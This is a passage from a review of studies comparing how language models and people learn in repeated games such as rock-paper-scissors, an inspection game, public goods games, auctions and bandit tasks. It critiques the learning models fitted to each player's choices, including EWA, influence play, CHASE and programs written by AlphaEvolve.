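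Cross and colleagues then told the GPT-4o version each bot's rule, and it won more than 80% of rounds against every bot except the hardest. It did nearly as well when it had to pick the rule from a list of all seven. The agent's main difficulty was therefore coming up with the right hypothesis. Keeping one past hypothesis instead of none helped a great deal, but keeping up to nine added little. Making GPT-4o's output more random, to get more varied hypotheses, made the agent play worse.

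A hint in the prompt worked better, raising the agent's win rates against the two result-based bots to 67% and 72%. The hint told the agent to watch whether the opponent's changes of move depended on the last result. The hardest bot remained difficult even when the agent had a full description of the bot's rule, which listed nine conditions in 352 words.

The agent only loosely resembled people. The distance between its win rates and people's was 0.53, compared with 0.17 between two halves of the human sample. Simpler versions of the agent were further from people, at 0.74 to 0.94. The agent's learning curves correlated with the human ones at 0.38, compared with 0.81 between the two halves of the human sample. The researchers didn't test whether the same hint helps people, which would be a more direct test of their explanation.

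### Four language models against the same bots

Wang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and open model GPT OSS 120B. They ran the games in November and December 2025, using each model's default reasoning setting and no added scaffolding for generating hypotheses.

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the nonadaptive bots, but less often than a player who knew the bots' rules would. Their advantage was largest against the two bots that respond to the last result. GPT OSS 120B stayed close to chance against both. Wang and colleagues describe people as close to chance too, although the human averages of about 40% were significantly above a third. None of the players found a way to beat the hardest bot.

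A model couldn't win this often out of habit. A player that upgraded every round would win about 90% of rounds against the bot that copies its last move, but only 5% against the bot that plays the move that beats its last one, because the two would nearly always tie. Against the bots that steadily upgrade or downgrade, it would win a third of rounds in the long run. That averages about 40% across the four simple bots. Always downgrading or always repeating does no better overall, so a model that does well against all four must be using the record of past rounds. The win rates are therefore good evidence that all three stronger models adapt in context, although they don't show whether the models predict the opponent or just repeat responses that have worked.

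The stronger models also reached a nearly optimal win rate sooner than people, who eventually caught up, so much of the difference in average win rate came from the early rounds. But the models had advantages that would speed up learning. Each prompt listed every past round and included an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy, and the model had time to reason about it. People relied on memory and took about 2.3 seconds per round on average, including time spent looking at the result. Giving people a full written record and more time would show how much of the gap comes from these conditions.

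GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on and the record of past rounds in its prompt grew. A player that ignored the record would have no obvious reason to get worse against a bot that steadily upgrades or downgrades. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model can't combine the information in a long prompt. Researchers could test this by showing it only the last 30 rounds. If the length of the record is the problem, the model's win rate should recover.

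All the players generally did worse against the adaptive bots. People and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of their rounds against the two hardest of these bots, which is worse than random play would have done. The three stronger models won slightly more than a third against the same two, so they avoided being predictable but hardly exploited the bots.

These results differ sharply from earlier ones. In 2024, Fan, Chen and colleagues tested older models in a similar ten-round game. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play, while GPT-4 could model its opponent in a basic way but still did worse than people. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to progress between generations of models. Ten rounds also provide much less evidence than 300, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Cross and colleagues ran GPT-4o for 300 rounds without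 the hypothesis module, and it was at or below chance against six of the seven bots when it chose moves directly. When it reasoned in writing first, it won 14% to 50% of rounds against the four simple bots.

### Three ways to predict the choices

Win rates don't show how a player arrives at its moves, so Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of model of the players' choices.

The first is their contextual version of EWA. It keeps separate attractions for each of the 81 possible combinations of moves in the last two rounds, so it can learn that scissors works well after one sequence and rock after another. A second set of tables holds the opponent's attractions. The model forecasts the opponent's next move by mixing two possibilities, that the opponent is an EWA learner and that the opponent anticipates the player's move. It then mixes the best reply to this forecast with the player's own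 learned tendencies.

The extra detail slows learning. If all 81 combinations were equally common, each would appear fewer than four times in a 300-round game. Patterned play produces far fewer combinations, but a player who starts without a pattern gives this model little evidence about any one combination.

The second is the recurrent neural network, which is more flexible than EWA but hard to interpret.

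For the third, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving computer programs by trial and selection. It starts with a program that gives all three moves the same probability. A language model (here Gemini 2.5 Flash) proposes changes to the code. The system fits the new program's parameters (at most ten) and scores the program on how well it predicts choices in games left out of the fit and how simple its code is. The scores guide the next proposals. This process searches for the form of the learning rule as well as the best parameter values, whereas ordinary fitting searches only for the values.

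The researchers ran the search on half the games and tested the resulting programs on the other half. The programs predicted the choices of people and all four language models better than contextual EWA did. They did about as well as the neural network for people and GPT OSS 120B, and better for the other three models. Wang and colleagues think the network overfitted, so its score isn't a reliable ceiling on how predictable these models are. Because the researchers split the data by game rather than by bot, the test doesn't show how well the programs would predict play against an unfamiliar opponent.

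### What the simplest good programs contain

For each player, many programs predicted the choices almost equally well, so the researchers selected the simplest one whose normalised likelihood (typical probability per choice) was within 0.005 of the best. The table compares the main parts of the selected programs.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
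| Entries in the value table | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 3 |
| Learns about moves not played | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entries in the opponent model | 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 3 |

The value table estimates how well each move scores. A table with 27 entries has a separate estimate for each move after each of the nine possible combinations of both players' last moves. The program for GPT OSS 120B has only one estimate per move, so it can't learn that the best move depends on the last round.

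The opponent model predicts the other player's next move. The three-entry version counts how often the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors. The nine-entry version counts what the opponent plays after each of its own moves, and the 27-entry version in GPT 5.1's program uses the opponent's last two moves. Most of the programs also include biases, such as a bias towards repeating the last move in the programs for people, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT OSS 120B.

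None of the programs accounts for how the opponent might be modelling the player, so Wang and colleagues place all five players at the first level of strategic reasoning. The adaptive bots are at the same level, so to exploit them a player has to reason one step further, working out what the bots are predicting and choosing accordingly. This fits the players' weaker results against those bots.

Wang and colleagues also refitted each program to the other players' choices. The programs for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 predicted one another's choices well, with likelihoods no more than 0.017 below the best. The program for people predicted the language models' choices significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and vice versa. People and these models therefore seem to play differently in ways that changing a program's parameters can't account for. The close match between GPT 5.1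 and Gemini is a reason not to make much of the difference between 27 entries and 9.

### Does a larger opponent model explain the wins?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger language models won more because they kept more complex models of the opponent, but the bots' rules give reasons to doubt this.

Simple frequencies can't predict a bot that steadily upgrades, yet people won two thirds of their rounds against it, so the value table in their program must account for most of those wins. A nine-entry opponent model would help against this bot. But it ignores the player's moves, which determine the next move of the bot that copies the player. It also ignores the last result, which the moves of two other bots depend on, and the stronger language models gained most over people against those two.

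The 27-entry value table includes both players' last moves, which is enough to learn the right reply to each of the six easier bots. The program for people has this table too, but after each round it updates only its estimate for the move the player chose, while the programs for the stronger models also adjust their estimates for the other moves. This difference could explain the stronger models' faster learning without a larger opponent model. It also fits older research on people, in which the estimated weight on forgone payoffs was often close to zero in games like rock-paper-scissors.

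The larger opponent model could result from winning. If a player keeps beating the bot that upgrades after losing, that bot upgrades every round and looks the same as one that always upgrades. Each of the six easier bots either upgrades every round or downgrades every round while it keeps losing and follows its rule. A nine-entry table can therefore predict all six during a winning run, even if the player relies on a different rule. Players who win more produce more such runs, so a program with that table may fit their choices better for this reason alone.

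Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the programs, under a prompt that described it as an expert in behavioural game theory and asked for models of human behaviour. Value tables and opponent models are standard in that field, so their presence in all five programs may partly reflect what the search was likely to produce. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that have passed a test of prediction, and don't claim that they are the real mechanism. In a small robustness check, they multiplied all payoffs by ten, which shouldn't change the best move. The likelihood of the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.491 to 0.462, still well above the one third for random play.

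The human program should be read with particular caution because it describes an average person. Wang and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the people, most of whom played only one game. The large spread in win rates suggests that some people had found the pattern and others hadn't, and Wilcox showed that pooling varied players can make them look more like reinforcement learners than they are. A separate program for the most successful people might contain an opponent model as large as Gemini's.

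Researchers could use the bots' slips to test these explanations on the existing data. The bot that upgrades after losing will downgrade after a tie. If a slip ends a player's winning run with a tie, a player who has learned only that "it upgrades" will expect another upgrade, while one who has learned the full rule will expect a downgrade. Each language model played 20 games against this bot, for a total of 6,000 rounds, which should include about 600 slips.

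## Human learning models fitted to the choices of language models

Wang and colleagues had a search program write a new rule for each player. Sohail and colleagues instead took rules that psychologists had already tested on people, such as influence play and CHASE, and asked which best predicted the choices of language models. They collected 2,099 language model runs and data from 251 people in two games, an inspection game and rock-paper-scissors.

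### An employer that anticipates the employee

In the inspection game, the participant plays the employee for 150 rounds. In each round, the participant earns 50 points for working when inspected or shirking when not inspected, and nothing otherwise. The employer is a program that uses influence play with some randomness. Its parameters come from an earlier fit to people.

The 67 people thought they were playing against another person. The language models received the same rules, with cents instead of points, and a list of the last ten rounds. Sohail and colleagues ran GPT-5, the newest of the four models (released in August 2025), 100 times. They ran Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4.1 about 50 times under each of two prompts. The plain prompt asked for a choice, while the other first asked for a prediction of the employer's move. GPT-5 received only the plain prompt because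 it reasons before answering anyway.

| Average payoff per round | Plain prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| People | about 27 | not tested |

Prompting the models to predict first helped all three a great deal. The earnings of GPT-4.1 with that prompt and GPT-5 without it did not differ significantly from people's, and all the others earned significantly less than people.

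An employee who flips a coin every round earns 25 on average, whatever the employer does. Under the plain prompt, three of the four models earned much less, which means the employer was exploiting them. DeepSeek's improvement only brought it up to the coin-flipper's average. Even people and the best models won only 53% to 56% of rounds, so the game leaves little room to show skill at predicting the employer's choices.

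The accuracy of the predictions fits these payoffs. An employee who always gives the best reply to its prediction wins exactly when the prediction is right. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer significantly better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini significantly worse than chance. If Gemini had made the opposite choice every round, it would have earned 27.6 against the same moves. Its predictions were therefore consistently wrong rather than random, as one might expect against an opponent that anticipates the player.

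### Fitted rules that cannot reproduce the play

Sohail and colleagues fitted reinforcement learning, fictitious play and influence play to each group's choices, and compared them with a non-learning player who chooses to work with a fixed probability. They then simulated whole games with the best-fitting rule and checked whether it chose to work and switched moves as often as the agents had.

| Player | Best-fitting rule | Worked: actual | Worked: simulated | Switched: actual | Switched: simulated |
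|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 33.6% | 35.2% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34.3% | 32.4% | 53.1% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1, prediction first | Influence play | 46.6% | 43.6% | 69.6% | 68.7% |
| Gemini, prediction first | Influence play | 23.4% | 26.1% | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek, prediction first | Fictitious play | 39.6% | 34.2% | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1, plain | Reinforcement | 4.8% | 59.1% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
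| DeepSeek, plain | Reinforcement | 1.4% | 66.2% | 0.4% | 6.6% |

For Gemini under the plain prompt, no learning rule beat the player who never learns.

The last two rows show why the simulation check matters. Reinforcement had the best score in the comparison for DeepSeek under the plain prompt, yet a simulated reinforcement learner with the fitted parameters works in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek worked in 1.4%, or about two rounds in 150. The comparison used DeepSeek's real history, which was almost all shirking, and any rule that tends to repeat the last move predicts such a player well. Based on its published score, the typical probability of DeepSeek's choices was about 95% under reinforcement, only slightly higher than the 94% under the fixed-probability model.

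DeepSeek shirked constantly, and its payoff implies that the employer inspected in about 64% of rounds. Working therefore paid better than shirking, so a reinforcement learner that tries working a few times will do it more often. In simulations, the rule fitted to DeepSeek's choices sometimes tried working, and its rate of working drifted upwards. DeepSeek itself kept shirking, even though its prompt typically listed about six inspections in the last ten rounds. This is nearly pure anchoring, which is not apparent from the label "reinforcement learner".

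When prompted to make a prediction first, DeepSeek worked in 40% of rounds. The model could therefore respond to the history, but it hardly did so under the plain prompt. GPT-4 showed a similar gap between predicting and choosing in the coordination game of Akata and colleagues.

Sohail and colleagues interpret the change in best-fitting rule, from reinforcement to fictitious or influence play, as a shift towards more sophisticated reasoning. Part of the shift may simply reflect the prompt. An agent told to predict its opponent's move and then respond to that prediction is already roughly following fictitious play, so it would be surprising if a rule without predictions fitted it best. However, the prompt does not require the second-order reasoning in influence play, which improved the fit for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. GPT-5 provides better evidence of sophisticated reasoning, because influence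 play fitted it best even when the prompt did not ask for a prediction. Still, the simulated player switched moves in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5, so the rule does not fully explain GPT-5's switching.

Learning rules improved predictions much more for most of these agents than for people. Converted to typical probabilities, the scores rise from about 53% without learning to 57% with influence play for GPT-5, and from 51% to 70% with fictitious play for DeepSeek when it predicted first. The gain for people was only 0.3 percentage points. These larger gains don't mean that the models learned better, since DeepSeek earned less than people. Sohail and colleagues set every model except GPT-5 to give its most probable answer each time, which removes most of the randomness that makes people hard to predict.

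The short history also affects what the fitted parameters mean. In a long game, a learning rule with a forgetting factor of 0.9 gives about 35% of its total weight to rounds more than ten rounds back. The language models could not see those rounds, so even if such a rule fits their choices well, its slow forgetting can't describe their memory.

### Rock-paper-scissors at three depths

The second game tests whether a player can work out how deeply an opponent reasons. The three opponents play at depths 0, 1 and 2, which are the levels of reasoning in CHASE. People played 40 rounds against each opponent, in varying order, while each language model run consisted of 40 rounds against only one opponent. DeepSeek had 566 runs with the plain prompt and 568 with the prediction prompt, and GPT-5 had 566 runs.

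GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents, and DeepSeek scored lower than people overall under both prompts. A win was worth 1 point and a loss -1. Each extra step in the opponent's depth lowered people's scores by 0.03 points a round and DeepSeek's by 0.23. GPT-5 was the only player to do better against deeper opponents, gaining 0.06 per step. Some of its lead over people may come from the conditions, since people had three seconds per move and no written record, while GPT-5 had a list of the last ten rounds and as much time as it needed.

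The prediction prompt, which was very useful in the inspection game, left DeepSeek's overall score unchanged here. It halved the loss per step to 0.12, so DeepSeek seems to have gained about as much against the deepest opponent as it lost against the simplest. The best-fitting rule also moved in the other direction, from CHASE under the plain prompt to fictitious play, which has only one step of reasoning, when DeepSeek predicted first. Asking a model to predict the opponent's next move may encourage exactly one step of reasoning, even when the opponent requires more.

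CHASE fit people's choices best, as in Buergi and colleagues' experiments. A related model called ToMk fit GPT-5's choices best. It also simulates opponents of increasing depth, but it adjusts its confidence in each depth by a rule of thumb instead of Bayes' rule. This difference doesn't show that people are Bayesian and GPT-5 isn't, because the two models gave GPT-5's choices almost the same likelihood. ToMk ranked higher because it has three parameters and CHASE has five.

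Sohail and colleagues then used CHASE to infer, round by round, how deep each player thought its opponent was. They counted only rounds in which the player seemed to give one depth a probability above one half, which excluded 45% of rounds. In the remaining rounds, GPT-5 mostly played one step deeper than its opponent, as it should, at all three depths. DeepSeek and people did so reliably only against the simplest opponent.

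Within each group, players whose inferred beliefs more often matched the right depth scored only slightly higher, and none of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. Perhaps the players within a group, at least the language models, differed too little for a correlation to appear, or perhaps the beliefs are partly a product of the model used to infer them. The choices alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

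### Fifty runs of one subject

When psychologists test 67 people, they learn about people in general because each participant is a separate draw from a varied population. Fifty runs of DeepSeek under one prompt are closer to fifty sessions with the same person. More runs give a more precise estimate of how DeepSeek behaves under that prompt, but they can't show what it would do if someone reworded the rules.

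Sohail and colleagues encountered this problem when they fitted the inspection game. The estimated differences between runs were close to zero for every group of language models. The vague priors used for people gave unstable group estimates, so they needed a more informative prior for the language models' group averages. That prior matters more to the estimates when an agent's choices carry little information, as with DeepSeek's constant shirking.

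Differences between individual estimates also lose their meaning. People showed a link between second-order weight, switching and earnings, but Sohail and colleagues found only weak and partial versions of it in the language models. If the true weights of the runs have a standard deviation of 0.01 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, true differences account for about 1% of the variance in the estimates. The rest is noise, so a researcher who used the estimates to pick out the "more strategic" runs would mostly be selecting on estimation error.

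Standardised effect sizes also become misleading, because the standard deviation here is the spread between near-identical runs. A modest change can therefore look very large. The prediction prompt raised DeepSeek's payoff by about 7 cents a round, which is an effect of 5.3 standard deviations, while psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

In the rock-paper-scissors study, the researchers used this similarity to join three runs, one against each opponent, into a single artificial participant with 120 rounds. Researchers would not combine different people's data this way. Joining the language model runs in different combinations caused no significant change in the parameters, which shows how interchangeable the runs are.

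Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used similar methods on bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs. One of their parameters measures how much a player favours machines whose value is uncertain. In a four-machine game, its standard deviation was 0.85 between people, according to Zhang's *Online Appendix for “Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans”*, and 0.08 to 0.31 between runs of the same language model. There were exceptions in a simpler two-machine task, where runs of DeepSeek-R1 varied slightly more than people in how closely they followed their estimates of value.

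A better sample would vary the factors that might matter, such as the model, the wording, the move labels and the order of the options, and treat each combination as one subject. By that count, the inspection game has seven artificial subjects. Across those seven and the human group, Sohail and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between switching and payoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.95. That wide interval is a better guide to how much the study can show about language models in general than the tiny p-values in its other tests.

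### Published human parameters as a player

The same problem can arise on the human side of a comparison if researchers replace people with one fitted model. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses self-tuning EWA as a baseline player alongside agents built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers took the EWA parameters from earlier research on people and did not fit the model themselves. They used a sensitivity of 2.39 and an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning for the starting attractions.

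The game was a two-player beauty contest in which the target was two thirds of the average choice. With only two players, the lower number always wins. For example, if they choose 20 and 50, the target is 23.3, so 20 wins. Choosing 0 is therefore never worse than any other choice, and 23% of the people in the comparison data chose it.

| | People | Self-tuning EWA |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice | 29.05 | 11.19 |
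| Standard deviation | 28.28 | 2.50 |
| Chose 0 | 23% | 0% |

The EWA baseline was far from human in every respect. Its average choice corresponds to between three and four steps of reasoning from a starting point of 50, compared with a little over one for people. The best Claude agent came within 0.02 steps of the human average. The test put EWA at a disadvantage, so these results don't establish that language models imitate people better than economists' models do. Each game lasted one round, so EWA had no earlier rounds to learn from, and its choices reflected only its starting attractions and its sensitivity. The researchers had also taken those values from games with more players, in which 0 is not always the best choice.

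People's choices were about eleven times as spread out as the simulated players' choices because people differ, whereas running one set of parameters many times produces many copies of one typical player. Among the Claude agents, the configuration that best matched the human average was not the one that best matched the whole human distribution.

### Predicting how agents settle on a convention

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) used learning rules to predict choices in a game where everyone's interests agree. Sixteen copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash played on a network where each had three neighbours. In each round, two neighbours each picked one of ten letters. They earned 100 points each if the letters matched and lost 50 each if not. Each agent saw its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. The researchers ran 432 games of 1,600 rounds.

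Fictitious play and reinforcement by average payoffs both predicted choices far better than chance, even while agents were still choosing among several letters. Fictitious play gave the actual choices a higher likelihood at all three memory lengths, and the gap was largest when agents saw only two interactions. Once pairs had settled on a letter, both rules predicted the choice correctly about equally often, since both expect agents to repeat that letter. Reinforcement more often made confident predictions that were wrong.

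Suppose an agent with a memory of two has played M and then P, while its partners played Y and then J. Fictitious play gives Y and J an expected payoff of 25 each and all the other letters -50. Reinforcement gives M and P a value of -50 because they failed, and zero to the eight letters the agent hasn't tried, so it treats Y and J the same as letters nobody has played. Almost any agent that looks at this history would choose Y or J, so fictitious play predicts choices much better in cases like this.

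Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that the agents adapt by forming beliefs about their partners, but simpler explanations fit the evidence equally well. In a matching game, the best response to the most frequent letter is the same letter, so an agent that merely copies its partners' most frequent letter makes the same choices as a fictitious player. A reinforcement learner that also counts forgone payoffs would make those choices too. The prompt also included an instruction to work out which letter was most likely to succeed next, much like the request for a prediction in Sohail and colleagues' second prompt. A game that rewards one of the players for a mismatch would distinguish copying from best response.

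Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models, which avoids some of the problem of identical subjects. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 94%, compared with 10% expected by chance. The histories came from rounds 100 to 200, when most networks had not yet agreed. So the regularity isn't peculiar to Gemini, at least for single decisions. Small differences could still add up over a whole game, and the researchers did not rerun whole games with the other models.

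### The same averages from different learning

Two studies of repeated choice without an opponent show that a language model's average choices can match people's even when it learns differently. With no opponent to react, the payoffs don't depend on the player's earlier choices, so it is easier to see what the player learns from past rounds.

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the player saw what both options had paid. In one task, the safe option always paid 0, while the risky one paid 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise lost 10, which made it worse on average. In another, the risky option usually lost 1 point but gained 10 one time in ten, which made it better on average. People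 usually choose the worse option in both tasks because they act as if the rare outcome were rarer than it is.

The table gives results for the models when every prompt listed the full history.

| | People | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose risky option, rare loss | 71% | 90% | 74% |
| Chose risky option, rare gain | 28% | 33% | 16% |
| Chose what would have paid best last round, average of four tasks | 67% | 82% | 84% |

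The models' choices in the first two rows fit the human bias, but a player can produce this pattern without underestimating rare events. A player who always picks the option that would have paid best in the last round makes no estimates, and chooses the risky option 90% of the time in the first task and 10% in the second. In the first task, 98% of GPT-4o mini's choices matched this rule.

The difference becomes obvious right after a rare event. When the risky option lost 10 points, the models avoided it in the next round and had mostly returned to it one round later. People reacted less at first. The loss affected them least three rounds afterwards, and then they became more wary again. Surprises also made people more likely to switch, whether to or from the risky option. Those who had just avoided it moved to it in 58% of cases after seeing it lose 10 points, compared with 48% after seeing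 it gain 1, a pattern none of the models showed.

Horowitz and Plonsky attribute the human pattern to a search for regularities in the outcomes, and suggest that people would find such regularities if they existed but language models would not. That may have been true of the models they tested, but the stronger models of late 2025 found the patterns in the rock-paper-scissors bots faster than people did.

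Zhang and colleagues' results on bandit tasks support the same point about performance. In the harder task, players chose among four machines for 300 rounds while each machine's average payoff drifted up and down. They saw only the payoff of the machine they chose, so they had to retry the others occasionally to see whether they had improved. The researchers fitted a model to the choices that scores each machine by adding its estimated value, a bonus or penalty for uncertainty, and a bonus or penalty for repeating the last choice.

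The table shows the results Zhang reports for people, two reasoning models from 2025, and UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for machines it has tried less. Regret is measured against the best machine in each round.

| | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 1,509 | 1,532 | 1,551 | 2,308 |
| Weight on uncertainty | 0.9 | -2.5 | -2.9 | -10.0 |
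| Bonus for repeating, in points | 5.5 | -2.0 | -2.1 | -2.5 |

The two language models did about as well as people but played differently. When a person was 5 points more uncertain about one machine than about another, the more uncertain machine's appeal rose by about 4 points. For DeepSeek-R1, the same difference lowered the machine's appeal by about 12 points. People also tended to repeat their last choice, while the models tended to switch.

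A negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that a model avoids uncertainty, though, because UCB is designed to seek uncertainty and has the most negative weight. The fitted model assumes that uncertainty about a machine grows while it goes unplayed, because its payoff may have drifted. UCB assumes fixed payoffs, so its exploration bonus for a machine shrinks with every try and hardly recovers afterwards. Its weight is negative because it fails to return to machines it stopped playing long ago. The language models may have the same weakness for the same reason, since their prompt mentioned "uncertain rewards over time" but didn't explain the drift.

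In the easier task, with two machines whose average payoffs stayed fixed for ten rounds, reasoning led the models to favor uncertain machines, as people do, but moved their regret further from the human level. DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, had a regret of 10.9, close to the human 11.3, but gave uncertain machines no bonus. DeepSeek-R1 gave them a bonus more than three times as large as people's, and its regret was higher, at 14.0. Ten rounds leave little time to benefit from what exploration reveals. Against an opponent, exploring too little may do no visible harm until much later, when a move that used to fail begins to work and the agent has stopped trying it.

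## Changes over rounds compared with human experiments

Two players can have the same average score even if one improves during the game and the other doesn't. To see whether language models learn as people do, researchers therefore repeat a published human experiment with models and compare play round by round. Public goods games suit this method because human play in them follows a regular pattern. In these games, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. In the experiments that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reviews, people start fairly cooperative and typically contribute less as the game goes on.

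Whether a model seems to change over rounds as people do can depend on which feature of the curve researchers compare. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine open models play a Prisoner's Dilemma that people had played on a grid of 625 players, each with four neighbours. They examined Llama 4, a 2025 model from Meta, in detail because it came closest to the human level of cooperation. Like people, it cooperated less over the early rounds and then levelled off. Its cooperation rate correlated with the human rate at 0.61 across rounds, but the changes from one round to the next correlated at only 0.28. Two groups of people wouldn't match perfectly either, so the fair benchmark would be the correlation between two human groups.

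Replacing a fifth of the Llama players with players who chose at random raised the correlation with the human changes over rounds to 0.47. Random players learn nothing, so a curve that resembles the human one is weak evidence of human-like learning.

### What a flat line can mean

If people's choices change over the rounds and a model's don't, the model may have failed to learn, it may have played the best move from the start, or its opponents may have given it no reason to change.

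| Possible reason for a flat line | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't update | Edit the opponents' past moves and see whether its choice stays the same |
| It opened with the best move | Compare its opening with the best response to what the opponents did |
| Opponents gave it no reason to change | Put it in a group whose play does change, or show it the record of such a group |

The last reason is easy to overlook when a model plays against copies of itself. Suppose each of four players contributes 5 tokens plus half of what the others averaged in the previous round. If all four open with 10, each contributes 5 + 10/2 = 10 in every later round, so contributions stay flat even though the players are responding to one another. If a free rider who never contributes replaces one of them, the other three follow the same rule but now see an average of 6.7 tokens after the first round.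 They cut their contributions to 8.3, then to 7.8, and eventually settle at 7.5.

An average can also stay level while half the players go up and half go down, so researchers need the individual curves as well.

### Play that stays level

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for static play. Groups of four copies of a model played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Contributing a token therefore cost the player 0.6 tokens but earned the group a net 0.6.

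Teo tested Qwen 2.5, an open family of models from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Half the models had instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Teo combined the models with five temperatures (settings for how random the output is), two levels of numerical precision and three prompt wordings, for a total of 360 conditions. The round-by-round human data came from 96 people in St. Gallen.

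| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in contribution per round | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.15 | -0.91 |
| Contribution in the last round | 13.0 | 15.6 | 8.0 | about 3 |
| Response to one more token from each of the others | 0.12–0.23 | 0.25–0.34 | 0.47–0.70 | 0.5–0.7 |

The first row averages over all conditions for each size, while the second covers instruction-tuned models with a neutral prompt. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by about 8 tokens and the models' rose by 1 or 2. The models' contributions declined in only a few conditions, all involving the 3-billion-parameter model under competitive wording, and by at most 0.63 tokens a round.

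For the last row, Teo told the models what the others would contribute that round, from 0 to 20 tokens each, and asked what they would contribute in response. The 32B model responded about as strongly as people who cooperate only if others do. Teo concludes that the model has a sensible response to others but doesn't update it during play. Teo therefore calls it a "static level-k player", meaning that training fixes how many steps of reasoning it takes and the history of play doesn't change that number.

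The flat lines alone don't establish this, because a group of copies with a response of one half can stay level indefinitely, as in the example above. Punishment is a better test because it gives players a reason to change. In another version of the game, players could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. This option raised people's last-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15, but Qwen's fell slightly at every size.

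The smaller models often punished the highest contributors, which gave players no reason to contribute more. The 32B model punished low contributors instead. For each token withheld, a player saved only 0.6 tokens and lost at least 0.75 to punishment. Players would therefore have gained by contributing more, but last-round contributions were no higher than without punishment. This looks like a real failure to adapt, although Teo warns that the pattern of punishment changed with model size and wording.

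People also tend to contribute less in the last round. When the prompt announced the final round, the 32B model contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one. However, the prompt that Teo prints for this test could confuse any player, because it describes a ten-round game but announces the last round after listing only two past rounds. The same model did react to whether the game had a fixed end, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when it had none.

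All these models had to answer with only a number, without writing out their reasoning first, and the neutral prompt didn't set a goal such as earning as much as possible. The results are weak evidence of how the much larger reasoning models of 2026 would behave.

GPT-4o clearly had room to improve its bidding in repeated auctions, but it showed no improvement. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had it bid in 15 auctions in a row and measured the gap between its bids and the theoretical optimum, as a percentage of the average optimal bid. In first-price auctions, the gap was 25.2% in both the first five and the last five rounds. In second-price auctions, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, it went from 12.8% to 14.5%, a difference chance could easily explain.

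With three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction is two thirds of one's own value. This is also the best reply when both rivals bid a larger fixed share of their values, so overbidding by rivals would not have justified overbidding by GPT-4o. A player who always bids 25% too much gives up about 22% of the available profit.

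Fifteen rounds may not be enough to discover this, since each of three similar bidders wins only about five times. The prompt encouraged the model to learn from earlier rounds but also warned it not to assume that patterns would repeat, because the values would be different. The comparison also lacks a human learning curve. Where people had played repeatedly, Shah and colleagues used results from later rounds, after participants had time to learn. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o didn't improve, but not that people would have improved under the same conditions.

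In single first-price auctions, all bids by GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, were within 2% of the equilibrium, so further rounds could hardly have improved them. If its bids stayed flat over repeated rounds, that would not be evidence of a failure to adapt.

### Play that changes

Even models from 2023 changed their choices in the repeated beauty contest, where each player aims for two thirds of the average number chosen. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and several others played six rounds against one another, and most chose lower numbers as the game went on. The stronger ones were close to zero, the equilibrium, by the sixth round. Human players also move towards zero.

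Ten copies of Google's PaLM playing together kept choosing numbers around 50, but PaLM's choices fell when GPT-3.5 was in the group. If all ten players choose 50, they tie and share the prize, so a player who imitates past winners has no lower number to copy. If one player goes lower and wins, the others can copy that number.

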